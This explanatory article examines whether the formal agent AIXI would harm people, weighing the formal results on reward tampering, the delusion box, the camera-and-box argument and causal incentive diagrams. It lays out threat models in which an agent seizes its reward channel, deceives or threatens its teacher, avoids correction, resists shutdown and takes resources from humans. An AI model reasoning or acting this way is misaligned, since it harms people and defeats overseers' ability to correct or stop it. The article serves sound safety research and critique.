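# Would AIXI Act Harmfully? Universal Agents and What Formal Results Can Show

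## What AIXI is and how the question about it arose

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world, observes how that world responds to its actions, and chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, introduced it in 2000 by combining two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, predicts data by considering every explanation that a computer program can express and giving more weight to shorter ones. Sequential decision theory covers how to choose well over many steps when outcomes are uncertain. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the weighted blend of explanations.

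No computer can carry out the calculation that defines AIXI, but it still features in arguments about AI safety because its definition is complete. Once someone fixes a reference computer, the possible actions and percepts, and a lifetime, one equation determines what the agent does. Arguments over how some future AI will behave usually turn into arguments over what that AI will be like, and Hutter's definition already specifies this for AIXI. So for more than twenty years people have asked whether the equation can show that such an agent would harm its makers, or that it would leave them alone.

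### The loop and the value of a policy

At each step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment then returns a percept $e_t$ consisting of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. The reward might be +1 or −1 at the end of a chess game and 0 at every other step. The environment is everything outside the agent, including the board, the opponent, the room, and whatever mechanism issues the reward.

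Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, set out the current notation, with rewards between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ maps each history to probabilities over the next action, and an environment $\nu$ maps each history and action to probabilities over the next percept. Together they give every possible history a probability:

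$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t})=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i\mid h_{<i})\;\nu(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i)$$

The probability of a history is the product, over all its steps, of the chance that the policy picks that step's action and the chance that the environment returns that step's percept.

To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole future of rewards. Kim and Lee use a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

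$$R_t=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}r_{t+k},\qquad V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[R_t\mid h_{<t}\right]$$

The return $R_t$ is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards weighted less, and the factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. The value $V$ is the expected return, given the history so far, if policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\nu$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the next reward has weight 0.1, the one after it 0.09, then 0.081, and all rewards after the first 44 steps together carry less than 1 percent of the weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, that point comes after 459 steps. So the discount factor determines how far ahead a consequence can be and still affect the agent's choice. Hutter's simplest version has no discounting and adds up rewards until a fixed last step $m$.

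### The universal prior

All this presupposes a known environment, and AIXI does not know which one it faces. Hutter's solution is to replace the unknown environment with a weighted mixture of candidates:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\;\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),\qquad w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

The double bar means "these percepts, given these actions". The predicted probability of a run of percepts is the sum of the probabilities that the candidates assign to it, each multiplied by the candidate's weight. $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment $\nu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so every extra bit halves the weight. The class $\mathcal{M}$ contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Every candidate has some weight, an idea Hutter credits to Epicurus, and simple candidates have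 far more than complicated ones, which he credits to Ockham.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI's prior ranges over reward functions as well as over how the world works. AIXI starts with no information about what earns reward and has to learn this the same way it learns that unsupported objects fall.

One technicality matters later. Some programs run forever without printing the next percept, and no general method can weed them out. The weights and probabilities therefore form a semimeasure, which Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define by the condition

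$$\nu(x)\;\ge\;\sum_{a}\nu(xa)$$

The probability of a sequence $x$ is at least the total probability of all its one-symbol continuations. If a candidate assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the only two possible next percepts, the missing 0.1 is the chance that no further percept arrives. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier work that interprets this gap as a chance of death, equivalent to entering a state where the reward is zero forever.

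### The rule for choosing actions

AIXI is the best policy for the mixture:

$$\pi^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t})=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$$

Here $Q^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and choosing as well as possible ever after, if percepts come from $\xi$. AIXI takes the action for which this number is largest. Hutter writes the same idea out in full for a lifetime of $m$ steps, with $k$ as the present step:

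$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\left[r_k+\cdots+r_m\right]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $U$ is the universal Turing machine used as the reference computer, $q$ is a program for it, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions, print exactly the percepts under consideration. AIXI learns only by dropping programs that contradict what has already happened. The bracket totals the rewards still to come. The alternating sums and maxima then work back from the last step to the present one, averaging over the environment's possible responses and taking the agent's best action at each step. A chess program searches its tree in much the same way, except that it plans against a hostile opponent instead of chance. The formula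 also covers noisy environments, even though the programs in this version are deterministic, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. Wyeth and Hutter treat the sum over programs and the sum over environments as equal up to a constant factor.

Suppose there are only two candidate environments, A with a program of 10 bits and B with one of 13. Their prior weights are 1/1024 and 1/8192, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of A. Now a percept arrives that has probability 0.1 under A and 0.9 under B. Bayes' rule multiplies each side of the odds by the matching probability, which gives 8 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.9, or 8 to 9. This single percept outweighs A's three-bit advantage, and B is now slightly more probable, at 9/17 or about 0.53.

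Suppose further that one step remains and that the agent has three actions.

| Action | Reward in A | Reward in B | Expected reward at odds 8:1 | Expected reward at odds 8:9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Before the percept, Left wins easily. Afterwards Right has overtaken Left, but Middle beats both, although it is the best action in neither environment.

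With two steps remaining and no discounting, the answer changes again. Middle gives 0.6 in either environment, so choosing it twice gives 1.2 and reveals nothing about which environment is real. Right gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent learns from the reward which one it is in and can get 1 for certain on the final step. Right is therefore worth 9/17 + 1, about 1.53, against 1.47 for Left, and AIXI chooses Right. It does this without a separate term for curiosity, which is what *From AGI to ASI* means when it calls AIXI's trade-off between exploring and exploiting implicit.

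The order of the operations matters. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes the rule with a discount factor and puts the sum over environments outside the later maxima. Taken literally, that lets the second action depend on which environment is the real one, even if the agent hasn't found out. In the example, Middle would then be worth 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 and would win, but only because the calculation uses knowledge the agent doesn't have. Hutter's version puts the average over programs innermost, so the agent has to give up some reward to find out which environment is real.

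AIXI is optimal in a narrow sense. By construction, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Shane Legg and Hutter turned that average into a formal measure of intelligence, on which no agent can score higher than AIXI. In any particular environment, another agent may do better. Kim and Lee cite a result by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that for every deterministic policy, including AIXI, there are environments where the policy's value keeps falling short of the best attainable value by almost a quarter of the whole scale, no matter how long it has had to learn.

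### What the later arguments turn on

AIXI receives reward as a number in each percept and maximises the sum of these numbers. Two environments that send the same percepts are therefore equivalent under the formula, whatever happens to the people in them. The formula also leaves out the intention of whoever set up the reward, so raising the reward by interfering with the mechanism that issues or senses it counts as much as raising it by doing the intended task. Such interference is called reward tampering. In 2011, Ring and Orseau studied AIXI-like agents with an explicit means of doing it, a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own inputs.

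**The agent's computation lies outside the environment.** Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, and compare it to a person playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses the buttons, but nothing in the game can directly alter the player's brain. Similarly, percepts can change which action AIXI's policy selects, but no event in the environment can damage or rewrite the policy. A real machine lacks this protection because its processor is part of the environment.

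AIXI cannot be computed. Hutter describes its actions as limit-computable, meaning that a program could print a series of guesses that eventually stops changing, but no one could tell when it had stopped. Wyeth and Hutter note that the exact agent may sit one level higher in the hierarchy of uncomputable problems, unless one accepts actions that are only approximately best. This is because when the estimated values of two actions approach the same number, comparing the estimates never establishes whether one action is better.

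Critics do not always keep the last two features apart. *The Problem with AIXI*, an essay in dialogue form, distinguishes them explicitly. It argues that Solomonoff's method is Cartesian and that this fault would remain in a computable approximation of AIXI, which would be a physical object that its surroundings could damage. The two features are still linked. Wyeth and Hutter observe that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its own class, so a world with an AIXI running inside it is not among the candidates that AIXI considers.

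### From a mailing list to a challenge

Doubts about the reward arose early. In April 2002 Hutter invited a mailing list to discuss the model, and one reader replied that it puts the agent's real objectives into the environment's program. The reader argued that the agent will find weak points in the part of that program that judges it, and collect reward without achieving anything, unless that part is as intelligent as the agent.

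AIXI became a test case for safety in a 2003 exchange on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was arguing with Ben Goertzel, who led the development of an AI system called Novamente. Yudkowsky's institute was a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Goertzel thought it was unclear whether anyone needed a systematic theory of AI morality to proceed safely, or could even formulate one yet, and he expected to learn more by experimenting. Yudkowsky replied that a builder can always defend this kind of intuition by appealing to some feature that the finished system will have. When he had told another researcher, Bill Hibbard, that reinforcement alone would not make an AI friendly, Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had forgotten about the credit assignment algorithm. Yudkowsky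 wrote that AIXI "provides an acid test of your intuitions" because it is a completely defined formal system, which leaves no room for such answers.

Yudkowsky proposed a test. Goertzel would state his strategy for raising a moral AI, and Yudkowsky would try to show that applying it to AIXI would wipe out humanity. If Goertzel had not foreseen this, he was to count it as a practice loss and concede that he was not ready to build anything smarter than people. Goertzel answered that he had not thought very hard about AIXI. "Nor have I", Yudkowsky replied, though he said he had spotted three foundational differences as soon as he read the definition. He also maintained that people easily solve some physical problems that AIXI cannot solve even in principle. This claim is about AIXI's competence and has no direct bearing on whether it is dangerous.

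He had in mind a danger he called silent catastrophic failure. For example, a programmer might believe that morality rests on rational self-interest and therefore build a purely selfish AI. While the AI is weak and depends on the programmer, it cooperates because cooperation benefits it, and everything the programmer observes supports the theory. Past some level of intelligence, cooperation no longer benefits the AI. By then it also understands deception well enough to tell the programmer the theory they hope to hear, so the programmer notices nothing wrong until it is too late to act.

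Goertzel said he had read nothing in Yudkowsky's writings that supported even a rough probability for such an outcome. Yudkowsky answered that the outcome arises from people and an AI interacting and depends on the mistakes that people tend to make, so it is "not the sort of thing that could be formally proved". This is consistent with the acid test, which concerned whether a stated training strategy, applied to AIXI, would end badly. A theorem could in principle answer that, because the question involves only an equation and a description of what the trainers do. Yudkowsky offered to demonstrate such a failure, but declined to prove that real programmers would pick a strategy of that sort, which is a question about people. He did not give the demonstration in this exchange because Goertzel never took up the test.

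In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. On LessWrong, a forum where many of the institute's supporters wrote, someone asked in a post titled *How many people here agree with Holden* why the institute seemed certain that its reasoning was valid but badly presented, when the reasoning itself might be invalid. In the discussion that followed, one sceptic promised to change their mind instantly if shown that AIXI is "going to go evil, using math". The sceptic added that Yudkowsky had had nine years to produce such a proof, and that one about a similar agent would do as well.

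The most interesting reply was that it is easy to specify formally what AIXI will do, but proving that people don't want this also requires a formal statement of what people do want, and the institute existed to work on the lack of such a statement. The sceptic called this an excuse and a very bad sign. Both had a point. "Evil" does need a definition before it can appear in a theorem, but a theorem about one kind of harm needs a definition of that harm only. The sceptic suggested a modest target, which was to show whether AIXI distinguishes between doing a task and manipulating its own input. Another participant then tried to argue informally that AIXI would rewire its inputs and defend itself against anyone about to unplug it. A critic pointed out that Hutter's formalism has no option called "change the input wires". Anyone who wants to prove something about an AIXI located in a laboratory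 first has to define that situation mathematically.

Hutter treated the question as open. In his survey of the same year, he imagined releasing a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain into society, and listed questions to investigate rigorously before trying it. He asked whether the robot would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward, and whether pure reward maximisers would be egoists, psychopaths or killers, or would be friendly. He called many of these questions essentially unexplored, but thought the theory could eventually give definite answers because AIXI is formal enough to analyse mathematically.

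People have since given three kinds of answer. The first is that AIXI is harmful because it would take control of whatever issues its reward and remove anyone who might interfere. The second is that it is harmless, at least to others, because it would stimulate its own input or wreck its own hardware, which its model of the world leaves out. One participant in the 2012 argument was planning to sketch a proof that AIXI is benign. The third is that the answer depends on details the definition leaves open, especially the choice of universal prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case, the "dogmatic prior" of Jan Leike and Hutter. This prior gives great weight to an environment that gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from a chosen policy. As long as that policy earns a tolerable reward in the real environment, AIXI never departs from it,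 and the policy can be any computable one, whether harmless or lethal.

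## The case that AIXI would seize its reward and harm people

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) starts from the fact that anyone who sets AIXI a task has to deliver its rewards through something physical, such as a key, a wire or a memory cell. Suppose an operator rewards the agent by pressing keys on a particular computer. The hypothesis that reward depends on which key is pressed is computable, so AIXI's class of environments includes it. It is also true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs as evidence accumulates. If some course of action would then let the agent take over the world and hold its reward at the maximum, AIXI would find and follow it, even if the operator had made no mistakes in handing out rewards.

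The claim that AIXI would tamper with its reward and the claim that this tampering would harm people need separate support. A machine that set one memory cell to its highest value and then did nothing else would be useless to its owners but would endanger no one. The argument is also conditional, not a theorem about AIXI. If AIXI's prior, means of acting and surroundings have certain properties, then it tampers with its reward and harms people. Most of the disagreement is about those conditions.

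### The delusion box

According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, a short wiki entry, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, which would leave its users unable to train it through that channel. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, put a similar idea into mathematics in 2011. They split the environment into an inner environment, which produces the genuine observations, and a box that sits between it and the agent. Every action then has two parts. One part goes to the inner environment as usual. The other is a small program $d_t$, which the box applies to whatever the inner environment sends:

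$$o_t=d_t(o^{e}_t)$$

Here $o^{e}_t$ is the genuine observation and $o_t$ is what the agent receives, including the reward. At the start, the program passes everything through unchanged. AIXI does not need to be changed, because an environment containing such a box is still a computable environment. The box also provides the "change the input wires" option that a critic said was missing from Hutter's formalism in the 2012 forum argument.

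Would a reward maximiser use it? Let $P$ be the probability that the agent gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth at least $P$. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, on the generous assumption that honest work earns a perfect reward if there is no box. So the agent uses the box, at the latest, when

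$$P>P\,\bar r+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The agent needs to be two-thirds sure of the box if honest work earns 0.5, and about 91 percent sure if honest work earns 0.9. An agent that already earns a perfect reward honestly never reaches the threshold because it has nothing to gain.

Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others. A goal-seeking agent gets a single payoff for reaching a goal, and the payoff halves with every step of delay, so it uses the box to fake observations of success whenever that is quicker. If faking success takes three observations and actually reaching the goal takes ten actions, the agent will use the box if it assigns a probability above 1/128 to the box existing. A prediction-seeking agent gets its payoff for predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to produce observations that are easy to predict. Only the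 knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, leaves the box mostly alone, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau say that they mostly offer "statements" and "arguments" in place of theorems and proofs. For the reward maximiser, the inequality above is a sound derivation, but it assumes that the agent has explored enough to make $P$ as high as the derivation needs. They do not derive that exploration from AIXI's definition. For the knowledge-seeker, they argue the point for a version that already knows the true environment, and they only expect the learning version to do the same.

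The second half of their paper puts the agent's own code inside the environment, where something could overwrite it. They consider a special case where the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and makes the box show zero. The best policy for a reward maximiser that knows its environment then gets reward 1 exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The proof takes a few lines because the case leaves no other source of reward. They call it "reasonable to assume" that the result extends to learning agents. It doesn't apply to AIXI as Hutter defined it, since nothing in AIXI's environment can overwrite its policy. The result still shows that an agent that has successfully cheated has only to plan for keeping its reward.

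The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their view of the world with a fake one, which blinds them. The reward maximiser only has to replace one number, its reward, so it can leave the rest of each observation intact and keep watching for threats.

### The magic box and the camera

In Ring and Orseau's model, a tampering device already exists and the agent already believes in it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, examine how an agent could form the idea of tampering from its ordinary experience of reward. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. They assume the box is always right, which sets aside the difficulty of judging how good the world is. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward.

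After a while, the agent has a long record of rewards and at least two explanations for it. On the box hypothesis, reward equals the number on the display. On the camera hypothesis, reward equals the number that the camera sees. As long as nothing has ever come between the two, both hypotheses give the record $h$ the same probability, and Bayes' rule leaves the odds where they started:

$$\frac{w(\text{camera}\mid h)}{w(\text{box}\mid h)}=\frac{w(\text{camera})}{w(\text{box})}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{camera}}(h)}{P_{\text{box}}(h)}=\frac{w(\text{camera})}{w(\text{box})}$$

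A million more steps of the same kind would not change the relative probabilities of the two hypotheses, which are set by the prior. If the prior gives both a reasonable probability, the agent remains unsure what it is supposed to maximise.

In an October 2022 article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that tests the two hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Suppose the display reads 0.4 and the paper reads 1. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because its reward arrives through the camera. For AIXI, every program that ties reward to the display then drops out of the sum, and under the remaining programs it gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees.

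The test could only have come out this way, because the agent only ever receives the reward signal, whatever people mean the reward to stand for. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that no observation can refute the idea that the signal itself mattered. Better judgement about when to give reward doesn't help, since the judgement in this example is already perfect.

AIXI would run the test if the expected gain in reward exceeded the reward lost by testing. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per step, successful tampering would earn 1, and the test forfeits at most one step's reward. Let $p$ be the probability that AIXI assigns to the camera hypothesis, and $m$ the number of steps left, with no discounting. The test is worthwhile if $0.3\,p\,m>0.7$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, about 2,300 remaining steps are enough. If the shortest program for the camera hypothesis is 20 bits longer than its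 rival, $p$ is about one in a million and about 2.4 million steps are needed. With a discount factor of 0.99, AIXI runs the test only if $p$ exceeds about 2.4 percent, however many steps remain.

### Six assumptions, and which of them AIXI meets

The 2022 paper is about advanced agents in general, and it rests on six numbered assumptions. Cohen went through them on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Paraphrased, with AIXI in place of the advanced agent, they are as follows.

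1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. AIXI meets this by definition, because it considers every computable environment.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and takes account of what information is worth. AIXI meets this by definition too, though "rationally" here means by the lights of its own prior.
3. The agent has no large built-in bias towards the box hypothesis and against the camera hypothesis. Hutter's definition leaves this open. It depends on the reference machine and on what the agent has seen so far.
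4. The agent can test the two hypotheses cheaply. This depends on its surroundings and on how far ahead it looks.
5. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, it is probably possible for it to gain the power to control its reward. This is a claim about the world and about the agent's output channel, so no definition of an agent can guarantee it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible. AIXI meets this only on average over its prior. In a particular environment it can go on doing badly forever, as the result by Lattimore and Hutter shows.

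So AIXI satisfies two of the six premises without further proof, fewer than the phrase "optimal agent" suggests. The argument is not a theorem because the other four still need proof. To make it one, someone would have to specify a reference machine, a set of actions and a model of the surroundings, and then prove those four premises for that case.

Cohen told Hear This Idea that he would expect the third assumption to fail for a chess program. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that includes planet Earth and a computer simulating a chessboard, so a program that has seen only chess would have no reason to consider the longer one. The difference in complexity is much smaller for an agent whose work already requires a detailed model of computers, cameras and buildings. Once the model includes these, specifying that reward comes from the camera adds few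 bits to its program length.

One of the hosts suggested that the operators could hold sheets of paper in front of the camera during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that telling the agent this is itself a signal. If the operators press a button to cancel a reward, the camera hypothesis becomes "reward equals what the camera sees, except when someone presses the button", which is slightly longer but fits the new data just as well. He allowed that many moves of this kind might make the hypothesis so long that the agent would never consider it, and said he would like to see people study the idea. For AIXI the proposal is at least precise, since each extra bit halves the hypothesis's weight.

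Cohen accepts that the fourth assumption fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards. If the agent cares about only five steps, a test that takes one step uses up a fifth of them. But he expects people to want agents that plan over long periods. For AIXI, whether the assumption holds depends on the choice of discount factor.

AIXI maximises reward by definition. Alex Turner and others argue that training a system by reward need not make reward its goal, but their objection is about neural networks and does not apply to AIXI.

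### What causal diagrams can rule out

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats tampering as a design problem and distinguishes two kinds. An agent can change the function that computes its reward, for example by rewriting the scoring program. It can also falsify the information that goes into the function, as with the delusion box or the sheet of paper.

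Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent steps on a tile that represents the user, the user corrects the reward function. Two other tiles switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. A reward maximiser's best policy is to set both rewards to +1 and then push everything into the goal area. In a grid with one diamond, two rocks and room for all three in the goal area, this policy gets a reward of 3 per step, while the intended behaviour gets 1.

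To analyse such cases, they draw a diagram whose nodes are the agent's actions, the states of the world, the reward function and the rewards, with arrows for causal influence. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to one of its rewards. For a standard reward maximiser, one such path runs from an action through the next step's reward function to the next reward.

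The path means that tampering is possible, but not that it would increase the agent's reward. An arrow means that one thing can affect another, but in a particular environment it may have no effect. If the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, for instance, the agent would gain nothing by changing it. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard agent "may" have a reason to tamper. AIXI is a standard agent in their sense because it maximises a sum of observed rewards, so it is plausible that AIXI would tamper, but the diagrams don't prove it.

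They are more decisive in showing that an incentive is absent. If no path exists, the agent has no incentive, however capable it is. Suppose an agent judges all future states by its current reward function and plans as if it always will. Then no path leads from its actions through later reward functions to what it maximises. The agent has no reason to change its reward function, provided that the function affects nothing else in the world and depends only on the state. On the grid, such an agent leaves the payment tiles alone and doesn't avoid the user. A similar agent that foresees that a new reward function would change its later choices also leaves the tiles alone, but it steers around the user so that nobody can correct it. An agent can therefore resist its makers even if it has no interest in raising its own reward.

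To address false inputs, Everitt and colleagues build on Bill Hibbard's proposal in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) to define an agent's utility in terms of its learned model of the environment rather than its raw observations. Taping a picture of a diamond over the lens then achieves nothing, as long as the agent's model still records that there is no diamond there. But the agent learns this model by itself, and the model may not match the designers' concepts. Someone has to write a rule that correctly identifies "diamond in the goal area" in whatever the agent has learned, and the agent can exploit any mistake in that rule.

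AIXI cannot adopt either remedy without becoming a different agent. It receives its reward only as a number, and it has no reward function to consult and no approved way to ask what the number represents.

### Hutter's guesses about a robot

In the 2012 survey, Hutter guessed at answers to some of the questions he listed about how an AIXI robot would behave. The robot's reward combined its own well-being, such as its battery level and the condition of its limbs, with reward and punishment from teachers. He answered "likely no" to whether it would take drugs, by which he meant hacking the reward system, because the robot would die and its long-term reward would be small. He also pointed readers to Ring and Orseau on this question. He thought the robot would likely improve itself, and would likely copy itself if it believed that copies served its goals. His entry on manipulating or threatening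 the teacher omits the word "likely", which the nearby entries include, and it is unclear whether he meant it as a prediction or a question. He added that many of the answers probably depend on the robot's upbringing.

The guess about drugs fits an addict who stops eating. It fits Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser less well, because that agent overwrites one number and keeps its other senses. A robot that did the same could still see that its battery was low and walk to the charger. The risk of death gives it a reason to hack carefully, but not a reason to avoid hacking. Hutter seems to have shifted his view, since he co-authored both the 2021 paper in which AIXI seizes control of its reward and the 2022 paper.

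Threatening the teacher gets only half a line, but it deserves more attention. The teacher is part of the mechanism that issues reward, so frightening or deceiving a teacher into giving more is a kind of tampering, and it directly harms someone. An agent could do this without taking over the world, as long as the teacher gives in.

### From a full reward to a conflict with people

Suppose the tampering has worked and the reward stands at its maximum of 1. It may seem that the agent now has nothing left to do. But AIXI maximises expected future reward, and future reward depends on the arrangement lasting. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward survives from one step to the next, and suppose that once lost it never comes back. The value of the agent's position is then

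$$V=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}p^{k}=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma p}$$

The table shows what the agent gains by raising $p$ from 0.999 to 0.9999. If the agent can do this only by taking a single immediate gamble, with zero reward forever if the gamble fails, then the gamble is worth taking when its chance of success is above the value in the last column.

| Discount factor | Value at 0.999 | Value at 0.9999 | Gain | Chance of success needed |
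|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 99.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.910 | 0.990 | 0.080 | 91.9% |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.409 | 55.0% |

With no discounting and a lifetime of 10,000 steps, the expected total rises from about 1,000 to about 6,300.

Discounting shrinks the gain, leaving very little for a short-sighted agent, but never reduces it to zero. AIXI's equation has no penalty for effort and no term for the resources' value to anyone else, so if the extra safety doesn't reduce the agent's reward, an arbitrarily small gain decides the choice. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen gave the example of an agent that can raise its chance of maximal reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. It picks the actions that do so.

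Discounting does change how willing an agent is to gamble. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 will risk a comfortable position only if it is almost certain of success, while one with a factor of 0.999 will do so at odds only slightly better than even.

In this argument, people are at risk for two reasons. First, they are a threat to the agent because they can unplug things. The article in The Conversation lists "meddling humans" beside asteroids and cosmic rays among the dangers to the camera. Second, even without hostility on either side, people and the agent would need the same energy. Cohen and Hutter argue that more energy can always add a little more protection, so the agent would compete with people for every usable joule on Earth to fortify its camera. The University of Oxford's news item about the research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, gives growing food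 as an example of what people would then have no energy left to do.

This is the weaker half of the case, and the conflict does not follow from the table alone. Removing people is only one way to deal with the danger they pose. Ring and Orseau also mention hiding and negotiating when they discuss how their goal-seeking agent might reach safety. If people also run the power stations, removing them makes the reward less safe until the agent has replaced their labor. And people may account for only a small part of the danger. Suppose they cause a tenth of the 0.001 risk per step, so that a successful takeover would raise $p$ only from 0.999 to 0.9991. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would then need about a 99.1 percent chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile.

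One of Cohen's own remarks supports the same conclusion. Asked why the agent wouldn't just modify its own computer, he answered that once things are going extremely well, actions nobody has tried become less attractive because something might go wrong. The same reasoning seems to apply to a war over the last joule of energy, which nobody has tried either.

Cohen answers such doubts with the sixth assumption. An agent far more capable than people would have a chance of winning so close to 1 that even small gains would outweigh the risk of trying. This is consistent, but it makes the harm claim depend mostly on how lopsided the contest would be. Cohen in effect agreed when the hosts asked whether a somewhat less advanced agent would cause a smaller version of the catastrophe. He doubted it, because such an agent would expect people to shut it down if it did anything that looked bad. On his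 view, an agent becomes dangerous only when people can no longer stop it, so good behaviour from less advanced agents is weak evidence that an agent beyond human control would also behave well.

The hosts also suggested protecting the reward mechanism with tamper-proof wiring. Cohen said his argument already assumes that tampering is very hard, since the agent would have to take over the world to secure its reward. One host thought an agent clever enough for that would find it easier to rewrite the memory cell holding its reward and stop there. Cohen replied, with the same reasoning as in the table, that a rewritten cell gives maximal reward only until somebody notices and switches the machine off, so rewriting the cell alone would not be the best plan under any hypothesis that fits the agent's experience. This answer works for an agent that has learned that people can switch it off and counts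 that as a loss. Whether AIXI can represent damage to its own hardware in that way is a separate problem.

Cohen expects several agents of similar strength to cooperate rather than hold one another in check. A defence against comets, for example, would protect every agent's reward at once, so the agents would have little to fight over and no reason to include people in their agreement. If the designers gave one agent the goal of thwarting another, he thinks the two would restrain each other only until either gained some advantage. These are judgements about likely behaviour that he does not derive from equations. They also do not apply directly to AIXI, because its class of environments contains no second AIXI.

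One host wondered whether the camera hypothesis matters, since even an agent that believed the box was the source of its reward would want to stop people from interfering, and that seems enough to explain the whole conflict. Cohen accepted that such an agent might seek power, but replied that because the box is assumed to measure how good the world is, the agent could use that power only to make the world better. He then replaced the box with a person who types in how satisfied they are. If the agent believed the person's real satisfaction was the source of its reward, it would have to consider how they felt about a takeover. If it believed the source was the typed number, the person's feelings would matter to it only while they could still reach the keyboard.

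## The case that AIXI would be inert or destroy itself

Two separate arguments conclude that AIXI might leave people alone even once it no longer needed anyone's approval. The first is that AIXI would take control of its reward and then do nothing more, because it would have nothing left to gain. The second is that AIXI cannot represent its own destruction, so it would sooner or later destroy itself by accident, possibly before it harmed anyone.

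### Quiet tampering

The best-known version of the claim that AIXI would stop after tampering is a joke by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post, quotes his tweet that no superintelligent AI will bother with anything harder than hacking its own reward function. The theorem is named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, and its target was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry about an AI fixated on making paperclips.

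AIXI's equation has no penalty for effort, so the word "bother" wrongly assumes that AIXI would prefer to avoid effort. Even after an easy hack, guarding the result increases AIXI's expected reward whenever it makes the reward even slightly more likely to last.

The argument therefore needs an agent that sees no way of improving its odds. Suppose AIXI is certain that its reward will stay at 1 whatever it does. Every action then has the same value, so the rule "take the action with the highest value" doesn't select one. The programmer has to add a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first action on a list. AIXI is inert if that action is "motors off", but if it is "full speed ahead", a robot running AIXI drives into whatever is in front of it, even though its reward is already perfect. An exact tie is unlikely anyway, because the universal prior gives some weight to environments where moving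 left loses the reward and to others where moving right does, and all such effects would have to cancel exactly.

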